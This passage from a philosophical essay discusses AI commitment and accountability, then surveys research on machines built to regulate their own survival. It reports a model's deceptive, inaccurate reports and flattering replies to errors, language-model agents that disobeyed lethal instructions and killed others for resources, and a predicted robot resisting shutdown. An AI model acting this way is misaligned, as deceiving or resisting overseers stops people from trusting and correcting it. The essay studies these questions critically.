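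Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the man would make the call if someone put the phone in his hand on Sunday, and that this is enough for a very weak commitment. But then almost anyone who can ever act on a norm would meet the condition, so it would exclude very little. He could also say, plausibly, that the man isn't competent to make such promises. That would excuse the man from blame, but it doesn't follow that he isn't committed. The example suggests that someone needs a capacity to adapt to be answerable for a commitment, but not to have one.

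Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a counterexample to the claim that meta-reflective capacity is sufficient for normative commitment. He borrows when his money runs out, finds another dealer when his is arrested, and persuades a friend to go for him when he is too ill to go out. He has an impressive meta-reflective capacity with respect to taking the drug, so on Fleig-Goldstein's account he has a strong normative commitment to taking it. But he thinks he ought not to take it, and he would be relieved if his efforts failed.

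Fleig-Goldstein would probably reply as he does to a similar example, in which a system recycles only to make people trust it so that it can deceive them later. He says the system is committed to recycling, but as part of a larger commitment to deception. Likewise, the addict might have one commitment to taking the drug and another to giving it up. But the addict blames himself only when he takes the drug, so only giving it up is a norm for him, even if the two aims are equally persistent.

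Very simple systems raise the same problem. The second forager, for example, adapts perfectly to its storage by following a one-line rule. Fleig-Goldstein accepts such consequences. He would call a toaster committed to toasting if it kept working when unplugged, fetched its own bread and ordered more online, and he allows that even a stream finding its way round a rock might have a very weak commitment. In his view, commitment comes in degrees, and having it doesn't make a toaster responsible. But the addict poses a different kind of problem, because making him more persistent would not bring him any closer to thinking he ought to take the drug.

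The counterexample also affects how much a test can prove. Fleig-Goldstein says that observing meta-reflection establishes a bounded commitment for certain, with no need to infer anything hidden. That is true only if meta-reflection is sufficient for a bounded commitment. If it isn't, the test establishes only persistence, and researchers need further evidence about how the system treats its own failures.

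Apologies are poor evidence of this kind, since developers can train a model to apologise constantly. Fleig-Goldstein complains that models often respond to the discovery of a serious error with something like "That's an excellent observation", and he doubts that more meta-reflection alone would fix this. It would be better evidence if a model reported crossing a limit before anyone asked, undid what it could and avoided similar situations later. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports count against its holding commitments. The planned remedy also comes from OpenAI rather than the model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will look for the cause and use training that rewards the correct behaviour.

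### Who answers for a failure

Fleig-Goldstein wants to know whether systems are committed because he thinks that accountability depends on it. An accountable system doesn't have to be perfect, but its commitments to the relevant norms must be strong enough. What counts as strong enough depends on the kind of constraint that causes its failures:

| Constraint | Example with a driver who misses a speed sign | Verdict |
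|---|---|---|
| Excusable | Another car was overtaking dangerously | Wrong, not blameworthy, still competent |
| Forgivable | The driver was upset about work | Wrong and blameworthy, still competent |
| Competence-undermining | The driver was drunk, and does it twice more | Wrong, not morally accountable, no longer competent |

He sorts constraints mainly by whether the agent can change them. A constraint is excusable if the agent couldn't reasonably improve it, as with ordinary forgetting, and forgivable if it could. It undermines competence if the agent can't improve enough. Because an inability to improve can fit both the first and last categories, a model that can't remember last week's conversation could be excused like a forgetful person or disqualified like the drunk driver. Which applies probably depends on how much the task requires the missing ability. His comparison with a pocket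 calculator supports this. Nobody would accept a calculator that was wrong once in a hundred times, but a model with the same error rate may be good enough for other work.

On this view, no competent agent is beyond reform. A system that keeps failing in the same way lacks the capacity to do better, so people may withdraw its privileges or shut it down as a precaution, not because it deserves to suffer. For current AI agents, much of the responsibility therefore stays with people. If a harness deletes the user's instruction from a summary and the model then violates it, whoever designed the harness is at fault. Ferreira reaches a similar conclusion without considering commitment. While a mandate is in force, the person the agent acts for is answerable, and some identifiable owner must always be able to shut the agent down.

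Moral status is a separate matter from holding commitments, because we can owe something to a being that can't be blamed. It is wrong to hurt a baby, for example, even though a baby has no commitments. Robert Long and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility that AI systems will soon have interests that deserve moral consideration. They named two main routes to this status, consciousness and *robust agency*. Fleig-Goldstein describes robust agency as the capacity to pursue goals through states like beliefs and desires. A system could have this capacity without being accountable for anything.

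His test might still provide evidence of robust agency. Some philosophers hold that to believe something is to be committed to what follows from it. If they are right, a model that kept drawing out the consequences of a claim as well as its resources allowed would believe that claim, and researchers wouldn't need to find the belief inside the network. But if very weak commitments were enough for moral status, the toaster would qualify too. And if a model did qualify, it would still be unclear whether consideration was owed to a single run, whose interests would end with it, or to the weights, whose interests every run of the model would share.

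## Machines built to regulate their own survival

Language models don't keep themselves in existence, but nobody designed them to, so this is no evidence that a machine couldn't. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) set out what engineers would have to build. They were writing about robots, which already had bodies and sensors, but they thought something was still missing because a robot, unlike a living thing, remains the same system when it is switched off.

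### Two design principles

Froese and Ziemke derived two principles from enactive theory.

- *Constitutive autonomy*: the system must be able to generate its own identity, at some level of description.
- *Adaptivity*: the system must be able to actively regulate its sensing and moving in relation to a viability constraint.

Froese and Ziemke call constitutive autonomy the "hard problem" of enactive AI because it seems to rule out the usual ways of making a robot. An engineer who designs a robot also determines its boundary. Artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies and varies the controllers that score best, has the same drawback, since the programmer must first specify what the program copies. Froese and Ziemke want engineers to design surroundings in which an agent forms itself. An ordinary regulator protects one variable but does not maintain itself. They expect an agent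 that forms itself to be unusually robust because it would maintain its whole organisation, including the regulator.

Adaptivity is easier to build if the designer supplies the constraint. Froese and Ziemke deliberately left "viability constraint" vague so that researchers could study regulation on its own. But they deny that a supplied constraint gives a machine its own standard. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had imagined a robot that must keep moving on a table without falling off. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that it must also stay on one side. Crossing the middle now counts as failure, but it matters only to the experimenter, not to the robot.

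Later researchers have mostly looked for alternatives to building machines that physically produce themselves. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) acknowledges that such machines have proved difficult to build, and recommends robots with self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving instead, like the habits in Egbert's simulation. It suggests modelling them with active inference, and cites a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food by minimising expected free energy. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues had objected that the mathematics of the free energy principle applies only if a system and its environment influence each other symmetrically, which would rule out interactional asymmetry. *The Problem of Meaning* replies that the principle may still approximately represent systems with this asymmetry.

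Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose that a robot should keep its empowerment above zero. They point out that switching a robot off can leave its battery full but always reduces its empowerment to zero, so empowerment tracks death better than energy does. In the forager example, how well empowerment tracks death depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Over one step, a doomed forager at position 3 has as much empowerment as a safe one. Over four steps, the doomed one has none, because every sequence of moves ends in death, while the safe one still has 1.58 bits. Maximising empowerment gives an already precarious machine something to aim at but, as Guckelsberger and Salge concede, doesn't make a machine precarious.

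### A robot with its sensors swapped

The best-known robot with an internal stability condition is one that Di Paolo simulated in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). It had a light sensor on each side and a small neural network that drove its motors. A rule changed a neuron's incoming connections only while the neuron's firing rate was outside a set range. Artificial evolution selected robots both for approaching a series of lights and for keeping their neurons' firing rates within range.

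Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, a change the robots had never experienced during their evolution. The swap poses the same problem as Ashby's microscope, because the movements that used to turn the robot towards the light now turn it away. At first the robots could no longer find lights. In most cases their neurons also went out of range, so the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots adapted and approached lights again. They also eventually recovered from large changes to the strength of their sensors or motors. Nothing in the robot detected that the sensors were the wrong way round, or even that it was failing to reach the light.

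The result shows that a machine can recover its ability to do a task by regulating something else, but only if the two are connected. In these robots, evolution happened to link stable neurons to successful light-seeking. Froese and Ziemke note that neurons could also return to their range without any improvement in behaviour. For example, a neuron that stopped responding to the sensors might fire steadily while the robot wandered in the dark. They say that designers can reduce this problem but cannot remove it as long as the range is imposed from outside. Leaving the range also doesn't harm the robot. It triggers a rule, and the robot would keep running without that rule.

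Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey simulated a robot that learned whether food lay towards warmth or cold, and relearned this when the food moved, without any change in its neural connections. The state of its slowest-responding neuron seemed to reflect which environment the robot was in. So this kind of regulation doesn't require Di Paolo's mechanism. However, Izquierdo and Harvey had evolved their robot specifically for this ability, whereas Di Paolo's had not encountered swapped sensors before. Iizuka and Di Paolo later built a minimal model of preference by giving a simulated agent two separate regions of stable neural activity instead of one.

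### Reward as a return to balance

Di Paolo's robots found new connections largely by trial and error. A machine that uses reinforcement learning has more guidance because it learns which actions lead to reward, but someone has to define the reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin defined it as movement towards a set point.

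Let hᵢ be the present value of an internal variable such as stored energy, and h*ᵢ its set point. The *drive* D measures how far the body as a whole is from its set points:

D = ( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the reduction in drive that it brings about:

r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1).

With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal whose energy is 3 units too low but whose temperature is right has a drive of √(3⁴) = 9. A meal that supplies 2 units leaves it 1 unit short and reduces its drive to 1, so the reward is 8. If the animal had been only 2 units short, the same meal would have reduced its drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungrier animal. But a second need can make food less rewarding. If the animal were 3 units short of energy and also 3 degrees too cold, the meal would reduce its drive from √(81 + 81) = 12.7 to √(1 + 81) = 9.1, a reward of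 only 3.7.

An animal rewarded for recovering might seem to have a reason to starve itself first. Keramati and Gutkin showed that it doesn't if it discounts later rewards, which means multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, with γ below 1. The total then works out as

Σ γᵗ r(t) = D(0) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ D(t+1),

so whoever maximises the discounted reward also minimises the discounted deviation from the set points. With γ = 0.9, an animal that raises its drive by 1 and then brings it back down loses 1 and regains only 0.9.

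The theory also allows for anticipation. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature, and rats that repeatedly receive it after a signal learn to warm up when the signal comes. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the learner accepts a small deviation now because it prevents a larger one later. López-Díaz and Gershenson considered restoring a variable after a disturbance insufficient for agency, but this learner also acts before the disturbance.

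Under the formula, death is no worse than permanent hunger. If a run ends when an agent starves with a drive of 16, the agent receives no more rewards, so its total is the same as if it had lived forever with a drive of 16. A designer who wants death to be worse has to add that separately. Penalising the agent by its drive, D, at every step can make the problem worse, because dying would stop the penalties. In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and colleagues compared several homeostatic rewards in simulated agents and got the best results by rewarding reductions in drive.

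### Bodies that can be damaged

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that the danger to the machine would come from its own body. Such a body can tear, overheat or give way under pressure, and its sensors can detect this as it happens. They argued that a robot that had to regulate a vulnerable body could have goals of its own, and eventually something like feelings. The paper does not report a working robot.

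Whether a soft robot tears depends on its material and the force applied, so it has a limit that nobody stipulated. But being fragile is different from being precarious. A tyre can also be damaged, yet it lasts longer unused in a garage than on the road. A soft robot would come closer to being precarious, as a bacterium is, if it had to keep repairing itself.

The body also doesn't determine how the robot responds to damage. Engineers could connect the same sensors to a program that avoids tearing or to one that seeks it. The second robot would destroy itself by exceeding a physical limit of its own body, yet succeed by its designer's standard. A body can therefore limit what a robot can survive without establishing that the robot ought to stay within that limit.

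Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried a different kind of vulnerability in *Need is All You Need* (2022). Their neural network classified images that could raise or lower its learning rate, so a mistake could reduce its ability to learn. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the researchers kept changing which labels went with which images, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. This is good evidence that vulnerability can help a learner. However, the researchers decided which images would affect the network and how.

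In 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put language-model agents in a simulated world where they used up energy and died when it ran out. When the agents were told to fetch treasure through a lethal poison zone, the proportion that obeyed fell from 100 per cent to 33 per cent. Some also killed others for resources when food was scarce. The researchers had not told the agents to survive, but the models had learned from human texts in which people avoid death. The agents' energy was a number in a program, and the models stayed intact when the agents died.

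*Robot Metabolism*, by Philippe Martin Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues, describes robots whose bodies are made of magnetic bars that can lengthen, shorten and join together. A robot can pick up loose bars, take bars from other robots and shed broken ones. One pyramid-shaped robot added a bar as a walking stick and moved downhill about two thirds faster. Replacing its own parts takes a robot some way towards constitutive autonomy. But it cannot make the bars, each of which has its own motor and battery, and a finished robot stays assembled when it stops working.

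### The dispute over what is at stake

Critics of these machines argue that a programmed energy variable is just a number that the designer calls survival. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, apply this criticism to homeostatic reinforcement learning. They say it replaces an external reward with internal variables but remains an observer's description of a system that maximises stability.

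A functionalist can answer that the variable should be judged by what it does. If low energy makes a robot stop exploring, look for a charger and remember where it found one, it plays the same role in the robot as hunger does in an animal. It doesn't matter that a designer chose the robot's set points, since an animal didn't choose its own either. Its normal body temperature, for example, was largely set by natural selection.

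The critic's better argument is that someone can remove the forager's limit. If they delete the line of code that ends its run at zero energy, the forager carries on. Nobody can delete a bacterium's need for energy, because that need follows from how the bacterium works. This argument is strong against simulated foragers but weaker against a real robot, which stops when its battery is empty even if someone deletes the battery gauge from its software.

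Froese and Ziemke reply that a robot with an empty battery merely rests until someone recharges it. Guckelsberger and Salge note that if nobody does, the robot will eventually decay. That is true, but it would decay in much the same way with a full battery, because it doesn't use the energy to repair itself.

EcoBot-II is a harder case. Chris Melhuish and colleagues designed the robot to run on electricity that microbes produce from raw biomass in onboard fuel cells. Froese and Ziemke agree with them that it is a partnership between robot and microbes rather than a machine with a metabolism. But if the robot could find all its own fuel, the microbes would die without its foraging, which would itself stop without their electricity. At that level of description, foraging and microbial metabolism would sustain each other, although neither produces the robot's parts, such as its wheels.

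Simulations also raise the question of whether a program could have real stakes. Froese and Ziemke say that enactive theorists disagree over whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing. They treat such models as thought experiments whose consequences are too complicated to work out by hand. A functionalist would count a simulated organism that regulated itself in the right way as an agent, though perhaps a simple one.

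### What would satisfy each side

Horibe and Suzuki state most explicitly what the critics want. They distinguish *structural* self-organisation, in which patterns form under constraints from outside, from *teleological* self-organisation, in which a system generates the constraints itself. An agent needs a loop with two halves. In *internal coarse-graining*, the system compresses its many small-scale details into a few large-scale variables. In *downward causation*, those variables then restrict what the small-scale parts do. A cell, for example, responds to a few broad differences between combinations of its molecules rather than to each combination separately, and its responses change what the molecules do next.

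A steam engine's governor has the downward half of the loop but no compression, while an image-compressing network lacks the downward half. According to Horibe and Suzuki, language models have both but still don't qualify as agents, because designers chose the objective that shaped them. By the same reasoning, Di Paolo's robot wouldn't qualify either, since he chose the range for its neurons.

They suggest disturbing a system's environment to find out whether the system generates its own constraints. A bacterium should reorganise itself to preserve its metabolism in ways that no fixed description of its goal would predict. This test can't decide the dispute by itself, because Di Paolo's robots also reorganised themselves after disturbances that nobody had prepared them for, and a faulty robot can be unpredictable without being an agent. Horibe and Suzuki accept that even a perfect match between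 prediction and behaviour wouldn't show where the system's organisation came from. Researchers would have to examine how the limit arose as well as how the machine behaves near it.

A functionalist would require only that the machine detect when it is heading towards a limit, weigh this against its other tasks, act early enough to stay in its viability kernel, and do all this in situations its training didn't cover. Homeostatic learning combined with Di Paolo's kind of adaptation might be enough, whether the limit was a number or physical damage to the machine.

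Someone who follows Man and Damasio would also require the number to reflect the body's actual condition. Damage would have to make the robot worse at sensing, moving and repairing itself, even if its software recorded none. A soft robot that mended its own skin and needed that skin to find its materials would meet this condition.

An enactive critic would want the robot to also make its skin, its sensors and the parts that do the repairs, and to break down if it stopped making them. Its limits would then depend on what it had made. If it built a new skin from a material that melted at a lower temperature, its safe temperature range would shrink without anyone changing its program, and it would have to regulate itself by the new limit. The designer could supply raw materials and suitable surroundings but not the list of essential variables.

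Engineers who want a useful machine have little reason to build one that has to keep itself going, because it would sometimes need to put its own upkeep before its task. Guckelsberger and Salge also expect that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop anyone from switching it off.
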